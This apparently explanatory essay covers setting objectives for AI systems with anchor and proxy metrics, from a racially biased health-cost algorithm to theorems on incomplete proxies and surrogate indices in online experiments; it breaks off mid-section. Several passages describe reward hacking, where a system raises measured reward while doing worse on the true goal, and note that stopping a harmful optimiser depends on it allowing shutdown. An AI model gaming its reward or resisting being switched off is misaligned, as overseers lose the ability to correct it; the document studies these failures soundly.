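# One Trusted Metric or Several Proxies: Setting Objectives for AI Systems When Conditions Change

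## What an anchor metric is, what proxies are, and what can change

Developers train and evaluate an AI system on quantities they can measure. These usually stand in for the outcome they want, such as better health or working software, which may be hard to measure or visible only years later. Developers can use one trusted measure or combine several weaker ones into a single score. Either choice can fail when the system operates in conditions unlike those in which they chose the measures, and some of those conditions arise only because the system has learnt to score well.

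### A health score that predicted cost

Large health systems in the United States run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and training target of one widely used product, along with the medical records of the patients it had scored. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people a year at the time.

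The product used a year of a patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race) to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. That prediction was the risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's own doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. The reasoning was that sicker patients cost more, so a forecast of cost also serves as a forecast of need. Cost was also a defensible target because the programmes existed partly to save money.

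The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed worse health. Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, they generated $1,801 less spending a year, so a score that predicted cost accurately had to understate their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that likely reasons include barriers such as transport and work, and the way patients and doctors deal with each other.

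To gauge the size of the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the score marked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase comes from the simulated swaps, not from a model that someone could train, and retraining changed the share much less.

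For the retraining, the researchers built three new models that differed only in the outcome they learned to predict: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows what the 3% of patients ranked highest by each model accounted for, in the third of the data held back for testing.

| Outcome that the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
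|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the three models differ by only a few percentage points in what they capture. Anyone who compared them on predictive accuracy might have chosen the most convenient one.

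The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing data and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The article presents this as a first step towards a better product.

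Later work has mostly used the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of confidential records. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used it to train two models to predict cost. One had all 150 available inputs, and the other had only the 128 that describe current health, without past spending or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is a good guide to future spending, but it pulls the ranking towards expensive patients and away from ill ones. So a designer who can only train on cost can still limit the damage through the choice of inputs. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two regressions that differed only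 in whether they learned from cost or from health. The racial gap was substantially smaller with the health target, a difference of 0.47 of a chronic condition. Both results support the mechanism, but because the records are synthetic, neither measures a product now in use.

### Objectives, anchors and proxies

The *true objective* is what the designers want, which they usually cannot measure directly or in time. For the care programmes, it was to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care. No database records how much each patient would benefit, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that even health alone has no single precise measure.

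A *proxy metric* is a measure that designers use in place of the true objective because it tends to move with it. In the health case, medical spending was the proxy. An *anchor metric* is a single measure with a strong, accepted link to the true objective. The count of active chronic conditions comes closest to an anchor in that case, because medical researchers widely use it to summarize a patient's overall health.

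*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner example of an anchor and a proxy. Only people who see a doctor can receive a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes, and Black patients in the United States see primary-care physicians less often than White patients in similar health. A national health survey gave every participant a blood test, so the test can serve as an anchor and the diagnosis is a proxy. A model can predict diagnoses with well-calibrated probabilities and still underestimate how many people in some groups have the disease.

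A *single-anchor objective* consists of the anchor metric alone. A *composite objective* combines several metrics into one score, as the index of health and cost did. Terms vary between fields. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), on algorithms that support human decisions, contrasts "target outcomes" with "proxy labels". Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use "anchor variable" in a narrower, technical sense, to mean one observed user behaviour for which the designer can state the probability that the user values the item.

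Nothing in a measure itself makes it an anchor. A metric is *credible* when evidence from outside the metric ties higher values to more of the true objective, and when the people who rely on the metric accept that evidence. The evidence always comes from particular people in particular circumstances. The health industry had in effect treated cost as an anchor. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it graded them on how well they predicted cost. Cost had the acceptance an anchor requires, but not the strong link to people's need for care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. But it could not stand in for need among people with unequal access to care.

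A metric is *brittle* when a modest change in conditions, or a modest effort to raise the score, stops it from tracking the true objective. Credible metrics can be very brittle. For example, a correct final answer on an exam is good evidence that the candidate understands the subject, but it stops being good evidence once the answers have leaked.

A metric is *robust* over a stated range of changes if it still ranks the options as the true objective would. Several proxies can be more robust together than any one of them alone, provided that the changes that make one misleading don't affect the others. Total cost and avoidable cost only partly meet this condition, because both measure the cost of care that a patient has managed to obtain.

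A metric is *hard to interpret* when someone who sees the score change cannot tell what has happened. Composite objectives usually have this problem. A doctor knows what it means when a count of chronic conditions goes up by one, but when an index of health and cost goes up by a tenth, the patient may be sicker, more expensive to treat, or sicker but less expensive to treat.

### Policies, rewards and reference policies

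The care-management score only ranked patients, but many AI systems choose outputs or actions. The rule a system uses to choose them is its *policy*. A chatbot's policy is a trained model that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A *reward* is a number that scores an output. In *reinforcement learning*, the system produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

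People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a *reward model*, which learns from human or AI judgements, typically about which of two answers is better, and then scores new answers. If a task's result can be checked, they may use a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether an output meets a stated criterion. Tests that run a piece of code are a common example. They may also add an *auxiliary reward*, which rewards another desirable property, such as brevity. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, regard both reward models and verifiers as lossy compressions of what people want. For instance, a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether it came from a valid derivation or from a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

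The *reference policy* is the policy before optimisation. It matters because designers observed the link between metric and objective on outputs like those of the reference policy, and have much less reason to trust the link elsewhere. A common precaution is to charge the new policy for moving away. The training procedure then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where β sets how heavily the distance counts. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. For a single prompt, it takes each possible answer y, computes the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and averages these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights:

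KL = Σ new(y) × log [ new(y) / old(y) ].

Suppose only two answers are possible and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. A new policy that gives the first answer 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the reference policy had given the first answer only 1% of the time, the same 90% would produce a divergence of 3.82, about ten times as much. The penalty is therefore largest when the new policy favors outputs that used to be rare, for which nobody has had much chance to check the reward. But KL divergence doesn't measure quality, so a policy can move far from the reference and improve, or move slightly and get worse.

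### What can change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which designers chose or validated a metric and those in which they use it. The term covers at least four kinds of events.

- *Different inputs or users.* SCORE2, a European score for heart disease whose developers calibrated it to average risk in four regions, does worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and of non-Dutch origin, as *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* reports.
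- *A changed relation between metric and objective.* An insurer cuts the fees that it pays, and the same illness now produces a lower cost.
- *A new environment.* A delivery robot whose designers rewarded speed on city pavements starts work in a park, where the fastest route crosses flower beds that the reward does not mention.
- *Policy-induced shift.* A chatbot earns slightly more reward for longer answers and comes to write answers longer than any in the reward model's training data.

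These overlap in practice, since new users often bring a new relation with them. The health case is hard to classify because the error didn't depend on any change over time. The relation between spending and illness already differed between two groups of patients in the training data, and averaging across the groups hid the difference. Training on new data of the same kind would have reproduced the error.

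Policy-induced shift should be treated separately because it can happen without any outside action and increases with more training. Tests on outputs from before training cannot detect it because the problematic outputs did not yet exist. Wang and colleagues describe the usual course. Early in training, high reward accompanies real quality. Stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial traits come to dominate the score.

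They define the *proxy gap* as the true value of an output minus its measured reward. A gap isn't always harmful. If a reward model scored every answer two points too high, it would still rank the answers correctly, and training would proceed as it should. Harm becomes possible when the measured reward puts answers in the wrong order. In *reward hacking*, a system gains a higher measured reward while doing worse on the true objective. The cost score wasn't hacked in this sense, because it went wrong without any optimisation against it. A bad metric is therefore not always the fault of the system that learned from it.

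The general observation is called *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he noted that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. In his example, the relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates had been stable in past data but broke down in the early 1970s, after the Bank changed how it controlled credit. The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. The law describes a tendency and does not specify how fast or at what point a measure fails, though formal models, such as those of features a metric omits entirely, can supply conditions under which it holds.

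### Ways to combine two metrics

A composite objective needs a *combining rule*, which turns several metrics into one score. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of metrics. Suppose an assistant writes three drafts of an answer, and graders mark each draft from 0 to 1 for accuracy (the anchor metric) and for brevity. The table applies four rules to the same marks.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Winner |
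|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Weighted sum (half each) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | C |
| Minimum (the lower of the two marks) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| Constraint (best accuracy among drafts with brevity of at least 0.5) | excluded | 0.5 | 0.3 | B |
| Gate (brevity adds to the score only if accuracy is at least 0.8) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |

A *weighted sum* lets a gain on one metric offset a loss on the other. With equal weights, the least accurate draft wins. Draft A wins once accuracy carries more than four sevenths of the weight. Draft B, the balanced one, does not win at any weighting, so a designer who wants balance cannot get it by adjusting the weights.

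The *minimum* rewards balance, but it gives no credit for improving any metric except the weakest, and it makes sense only if a score of 0.5 for accuracy is comparable to 0.5 for brevity. A *constraint* treats one metric as a requirement and maximises the other. The result then depends on where the designer sets the requirement. For example, if the floor for brevity were 0.2, draft A would qualify and win. A *gate* credits the other metrics only when the anchor metric is satisfied, so brevity cannot compensate for a wrong answer, but brevity still affects how accurate drafts rank against each other.

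Proxies are commonly combined in a weighted sum. Milli and colleagues call a linear combination of user behaviours the standard approach in recommendation systems. They object that each behaviour adds the same amount regardless of the others, so the sum cannot represent what a combination of behaviours reveals. The weights can also be known only to the people who set them. The main text of the 2019 health study describes an index of health and cost without giving its weights, so a reader cannot work out how much spending was equivalent to one chronic condition.

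No rule for combining metrics can show that those metrics have stopped tracking the objective, so somebody has to compare the score with a measurement that did not go into it. In the health case, a check on predicted cost would have found little wrong, because actual costs matched the predictions for both groups. The doctors who reviewed the referrals corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores and 26.9% in one that picked those with the worst predicted health within each band. Obermeyer and colleagues found the failure because they could link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results.

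According to *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, the developer and the hospitals could have made that comparison before deployment by checking the predictions for each group against linked claims and clinical records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on the same three candidate targets and reports that a sample of only 1,024 patients was enough to choose the least biased one.

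Anyone who wants to know why an objective held up or failed, in medicine or in the training of a language model, needs the answers to four questions:

1. What did the designers measure, and what did it stand for?
2. How did they combine the metrics?
3. What changed between the conditions in which they chose the metrics and the conditions of use?
4. How did anyone notice the failure?

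## What happens to the things a metric leaves out

The care-management programmes had a limited number of places, so a place given to an expensive patient was unavailable to a sicker one. The same conflict arises whenever a measured good and an unmeasured one depend on the same limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this conflict mathematically and proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective eventually does harm. In the model, every measurement is accurate and the objective's only fault is that it leaves something out.

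### A budget and an incomplete score

The model describes the state of the world as a list of *n* numbers, its *features*. *True utility* is a number that represents the true objective, and it depends on all *n* features and rises when any of them rises. *Proxy utility* depends on only *k* of the features, with *k* smaller than *n*, and rises with each of those. The features the proxy omits are called *unmentioned*.

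A state is *feasible* if the total cost of its features stays within a budget and no feature falls below its lower bound. The system starts in some state and moves through feasible states until proxy utility approaches the highest value it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content feed that has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they optimise those two. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value, and the same happens with every other pair of features.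 If no feature can fall below zero, the best feed has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20, while the feed with the most revenue and engagement quality has about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.14.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds

The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, and uses an example small enough to follow by hand. It has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Both have a lower bound of 0, and true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if

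2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the unit before it. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Suppose the system starts at (3,3), where the cost is 8 + 8 = 16 and true utility is 6. Four units of the budget are unspent, so the system can raise x to 3.58 without changing y. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. Lowering y from 3 to 2 frees four units of budget, enough to raise x to 4. Lowering y to 1 frees two more units, and lowering it to 0 frees one more. Neth gives the first and last rows of the table below. The rows between them follow from the cost formula if the system uses up the unspent budget first.

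| x (the proxy) | y | Cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last two units of y adds only a quarter of a unit of x. The system still makes this trade because y has no weight in the proxy, so any gain in x outweighs any loss of y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this. When the system settles in a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits must be at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing proxy utility, which does not depend on it. Using those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes would raise proxy utility, so the original state could not have maximised it.

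The key step is the claim that lowering an unmentioned feature always frees something the system can use. The argument fails when neglecting that feature also damages the measured one, as when a tutor ignores a pupil's motivation and test scores drop too. However, the proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with the measured feature. Neth points out that it therefore also covers a proxy that designers chose only because it correlates with what they want.

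### When this makes things worse

Pushing a feature to its lower bound may do no harm. In another of Neth's examples, x and y together may not exceed 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y counts the same towards that limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so the best feasible state has as little x as possible. Maximising the proxy then maximises true utility. Showing that proxy optimisation is harmful therefore requires a further condition that rules out cases like this.

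Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below the chosen level. Their second theorem shows that Compactness holds exactly when, for any level of true utility, however low, optimising the proxy will leave true utility at or below that level if the lower bound of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

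Neth finds the condition too weak because of that proviso. The two-feature example satisfies Compactness, yet a system that starts at (2,2), with a true utility of 4, also ends at (4.25, 0), where true utility is slightly higher. The lower bound on y limits the damage. If y could fall to −10, the system would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of x, and true utility would end at about −5.68. So designers can use Compactness to work out how bad the outcome would be if the bounds were low, but they may not know whether the bounds are low.

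Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of feasible states extends without limit towards lower values of the features. Neth gives an example that replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as the old one did, so the best state is still the balanced one and optimising x still leads to the corner. Compactness now fails, although a condition meant to explain the harm should not depend on how utility is scaled.

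Neth offers two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. When it holds, the proxy cannot lead to the best state, because it pushes every unmentioned feature to its lower bound. In the two-feature example, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), so Minimal Balance holds from any starting state.

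*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some feature the metric leaves out starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds from (3,3), where the start is worth 6 and no feasible state without y is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2,2).

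Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both assume less about true utility than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only a fact about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from worse to better. Neth's defence of Actual Balance relies on the world already being somewhat well rounded. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications may gain at first by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers makes up for having no significance at all.

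Much therefore depends on how good the starting state is. Actual Balance is plausible for an institution that people have adjusted over decades to serve many purposes. It is much less plausible for a system that starts in a poor state, which optimizing even a crude proxy may improve. Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it, as an example with three features shows below.

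### Measuring the loss, and adding a second metric

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state that the proxy selects. It is the most utility that designers could give up to find and optimise the true objective without doing worse than they would with the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy selects, so it is positive when doing nothing would have been better. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss. Both definitions assume that the proxy selects a single state. If it selects several, Neth suggests using the worst.

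Neth's example has only one measured feature and one unmeasured one, so it cannot show what a composite objective would do. The following extension is original arithmetic and does not come from Neth's paper. Add a third feature z, again with a lower bound of 0, let true utility be x + y + z, and let the budget be

2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 30.

The system starts at (3,3,3), which costs 24 and is worth 9. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature and is worth 9.97. The table gives both kinds of loss for the two-feature and three-feature examples.

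| Start | Objective | Final state | True utility | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3), worth 6 | x | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2,2), worth 4 | x | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3,3,3), worth 9 | x | (4.81, 0, 0) | 4.81 | 5.16 | 4.19 |
| (3,3,3), worth 9 | x + y | (3.86, 3.86, 0) | 7.72 | 2.25 | 1.28 |

Adding y to the objective cuts the actual loss by more than two thirds, but the outcome is still worse than the start. All of the improvement comes from protecting y. The unmeasured feature z falls to 0 under either objective. If z could fall to −10, optimizing the composite objective would push it there, and the outcome would be about −2.19. Replacing the sum with the minimum of x and y would lead to the same final state.

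The three-feature example also shows that Actual Balance is not necessary for harm. The condition fails here, because a state with no y can be worth as much as 7.72 if x and z share the budget. Optimising x alone from (2,2,2) still lowers the value from 6 to 4.81.

A composite objective can include every feature that matters and still lead to a bad outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every such feature but trade the features off at the wrong rates. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states form a bounded set, then for practically any state on this frontier, however bad, some proxy of this kind leads there. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI agent cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction,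 but still gives up satisfaction entirely. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it gives no probability that training would produce one.

The three-feature budget shows roughly how wrong the weights have to be to cause harm. With equal weights, the system reaches the best state. If x counts four times as much as y and as z, the system ends at a value of 8.97, just below its starting value of 9. If x counts eight times as much, it ends at 7.75, about as badly as if the objective had left z out. If x counts 28 times as much, it ends at (4.81, 0, 0), the same state that x alone produces. A composite objective with lopsided enough weights is therefore a single-metric objective in practice, even if its documentation lists three metrics.

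The same arithmetic can give a less bleak result if the AI system also responds to the true objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In their version, an AI system has absorbed the true objective to some degree, so it responds partly to that and partly to its measured reward. Unmeasured qualities then get less effort than they should, but not necessarily none. If the measured reward for x and the true objective had equal influence in the three-feature example, x would in effect count twice as much as y or z, and the system would end at 9.72, better than it started. If the measured reward had three quarters of the influence, it would end at 8.97. The extreme result therefore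 depends on a system that responds only to its measured reward. Wang and Huang treat the size of that reward's influence as something to estimate by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

### What each remedy has to measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main proposal is to change the proxy over time. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the true utility that a small increase adds, divided by the resources the increase uses. At each step, the designers build a proxy from the most and least sensitive features and hold the others constant, so that the system moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. In the three-feature example, the state (4,3,1) is worth 8, and at that point z is the most sensitive feature and x the least. Optimising x + z while y stays at 3 leads to (3.46, 3, 3.46), worth 9.92. A second step, with x and y, raises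 this to 9.96, and further steps approach the best state.

For the procedure to work, the designers must be able to measure any feature when its turn comes and tell how much true utility each would add in the current state. They must also keep every feature outside the current proxy constant, including features they may be unable to observe. Neth objects that people use proxies precisely because they cannot do these things. The proof that the procedure reaches the best state also relies on Compactness and on assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

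Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the more modest result that a proxy made of the most sensitive features improves matters near the current state. This holds as long as the system lowers an unmentioned feature only as far as it must to raise a mentioned one, and moves slowly enough for people to revise the proxy in time. Without the first condition, the system might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Keeping the unmentioned features constant would also help. In the two-feature example, it would stop the system at (3.58, 3), worth 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. But designers would have to monitor features that they left out because they could not measure them or had not thought of them.

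A designer can require a system to do well on every proxy in a set without knowing true utility at each step, but the set needs at least one proxy for every feature that matters. Neth accepts that several indicators may be better than one, as when governments judge welfare by more than gross domestic product, but notes that a set of proxies can still miss what nobody can measure. Several proxies for the same feature do not fill that gap, and their errors may be correlated. Even a set that covers every feature can give those features the wrong weights.

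Neth's own suggestion, *chill optimisation*, requires the least information. Designers optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or which feature is responsible. From (3,3), they would stop at 6.58. From (2,2), if the system again leaves y unchanged until the budget runs out, true utility climbs to 6 at (4,2) before it falls towards 4.25, so stopping at the peak yields a gain of 2 instead of 0.25. An anchor metric that is too slow or expensive to train on could show designers when to stop.

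The direction of true utility can still be hard to observe. The effects of optimisation may appear late, and designers who notice the decline only when x has reached 4.17 will stop with a true utility of 5.17, well below its value at a starting point of (3,3). True utility may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster or an adversary's actions, and stopping would then end an optimisation that was doing good. Unrelated improvements may also hide the damage. True utility might fall from the first step, in which case the method limits the loss but brings no gain. With an AI system, the method also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

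Stopping is the easiest of these remedies to put into practice because a rough outside check can be enough. Changing the proxy could give the best result, but it requires most of the knowledge that designers lacked when they resorted to a proxy.

### The long run and uncertainty

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there. In the two-feature example, the decline begins as soon as the budget runs out, but that follows from the route the example assumes. Neth notes that any claim about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the system moves. A developer therefore cannot use the theorems to predict whether another week of training will help or harm, and a proxy that fails in the limit may be useful for as long as anyone intends to optimise it.

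The model also contains no uncertainty. The system has full information about the resources each state requires, and it reaches the states it aims for. Neth sketches one way to add uncertainty, by treating each feature as an expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theorems still hold, but true utility would then depend only on the separate averages. It would not reflect whether two features tend to fail together, which may matter a great deal to the people affected.

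Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat both the environment and the designers' true reward as random, and measure how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed proxy for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. An agent that acts at random is safe under the same conditions, because serious harm takes competence. An agent with the right limits on its capability does better, producing valuable outcomes, which agrees with the case for stopping early. The result assumes that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill leads to far worse outcomes than acting without any knowledge, which readers may dispute.

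## Online experiments: a slow outcome and its quick substitutes

Neth advises stopping optimisation when true utility starts to fall, but this requires an outside check that detects the fall in time. Companies that tune recommendation systems rarely have one. They want people to keep using the service for months or years, but they have to decide within weeks whether to launch a change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), written after a day-long workshop, sets out what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities had learned about this problem.

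Companies usually test changes to a service with an *A/B test*. They assign users at random to the existing version (the control group) or a changed one (the treatment group), and the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the *treatment effect*. In the workshop's standard case, a team has changed a ranking algorithm. After seven days it can count clicks, likes, comments and return visits, but it wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily active users after six months. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months, so they cannot wait half a year for every result.

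Companies call the outcome they care about the *north star*. It is an anchor metric in the broad sense, unlike the single user signal that Milli and colleagues call an anchor variable. It is still only a measure, since a count of active users shows little about whether the service benefits them. A north star may be unusable in a short test because it lies in the future, or it may be available immediately but so noisy that only an enormous test could detect an effect on it. Companies use proxies in both cases, but the proxies fail in different ways.

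### Predicting an outcome that lies in the future

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Let A be the treatment (1 or 0), S the short-term measures, X what the analyst knew about each person beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. The new experiment contains A, S and X. A historical dataset contains S, X and Y, and doesn't need to record any treatment. From the historical data, the analyst estimates the *surrogate index*,

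μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average long-term outcome among people with short-term measures s and characteristics x. The analyst then computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the groups:

estimated effect on Y = E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0].

In this example with invented numbers, a streaming service's only short-term measure is whether a user watches regularly in the first two weeks. In past data, 80% of regular viewers and 50% of other users were still subscribed six months later. In a new test, 40% of the control group and 50% of the treatment group watch regularly. The index averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% for the control group and 65% for the treatment group, so the estimated gain is three percentage points.

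The estimate is valid under two assumptions, given below in the notation of *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and G indicates which of the two datasets a person belongs to.

- *Surrogacy:* Y ⊥ A | S, X in the experiment. Among people with the same short-term measures and characteristics, the treatment gives no further information about the long-term outcome. A regular viewer in the treatment group must be as likely to stay as a regular viewer in the control group.
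- *Comparability:* Y ⊥ G | S, X. People with the same short-term measures and characteristics have the same long-term prospects in both datasets. The old rates of 80% and 50% must still hold.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at several sites in California, in a programme meant to help welfare recipients find work. They show that an analyst could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years using only employment in the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

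The index can give a more precise estimate of the training's effect than the employment data it forecasts. If surrogacy holds, the variation in later employment that the short-term measures cannot explain has nothing to do with the training, and the index leaves it out. But the standard error then covers only sampling noise and does not account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. Sigerson and colleagues point out that when the short-term measures explain little of the outcome, the index hardly varies from person to person, so a poor index can produce an especially narrow confidence interval.

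*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a commercial example in which the outcome was revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue customers eventually brought in. Choosing whom to treat using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. So how a team turns early measures into a score can matter even when the measures are good.

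### When the relation changes

Comparability fails when the relation between the short-term measures and the outcome changes after the historical data end. The table below continues the streaming example with four possible futures. The surrogate index gives a gain of three points in all four because it uses the old rates.

| What happens in the next six months | Regular viewers who stay | Others who stay | Control group | Treatment group | True effect |
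|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 50% | 62% | 65% | +3 |
| A price rise drives out users of both kinds | 70% | 40% | 52% | 55% | +3 |
| Regular viewing becomes a weaker sign of loyalty | 65% | 55% | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| A rival service attracts the keenest viewers | 50% | 60% | 56% | 55% | −1 |

The price rise violates comparability as defined, but the estimated effect still holds because the rise lowers both rates equally. The estimate would be wrong if the gap between the rates changed. More data from before that change would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and the company could discover the error only by keeping its control group for six months.

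The company can also cause the change itself. A participant in the workshop described a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. The team then sends users a notification every seven days, which raises engagement on day 7 for a reason that was absent from those experiments. This is policy-induced shift, caused by people trying to improve a metric, without a learning algorithm.

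Surrogacy can also fail because a feature usually stays in place after launch and continues to affect users after the short-term measurements end. If the treatment in the streaming example gradually irritated regular viewers, so that 72% of them stayed instead of 80%, the treatment group would end at 61%, below the control group's 62%. Advertising can have slow effects like this. Sigerson and colleagues cite a long experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which the effects of more advertising could be more than twice as large after one year as after two months. Predictions of the long-term effects from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

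### Two positive links and a negative total

A treatment can lower a long-term outcome even when it raises a short-term measure that itself raises that outcome. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A direct harmful effect, like the irritation above, can cause it, but it can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measure.

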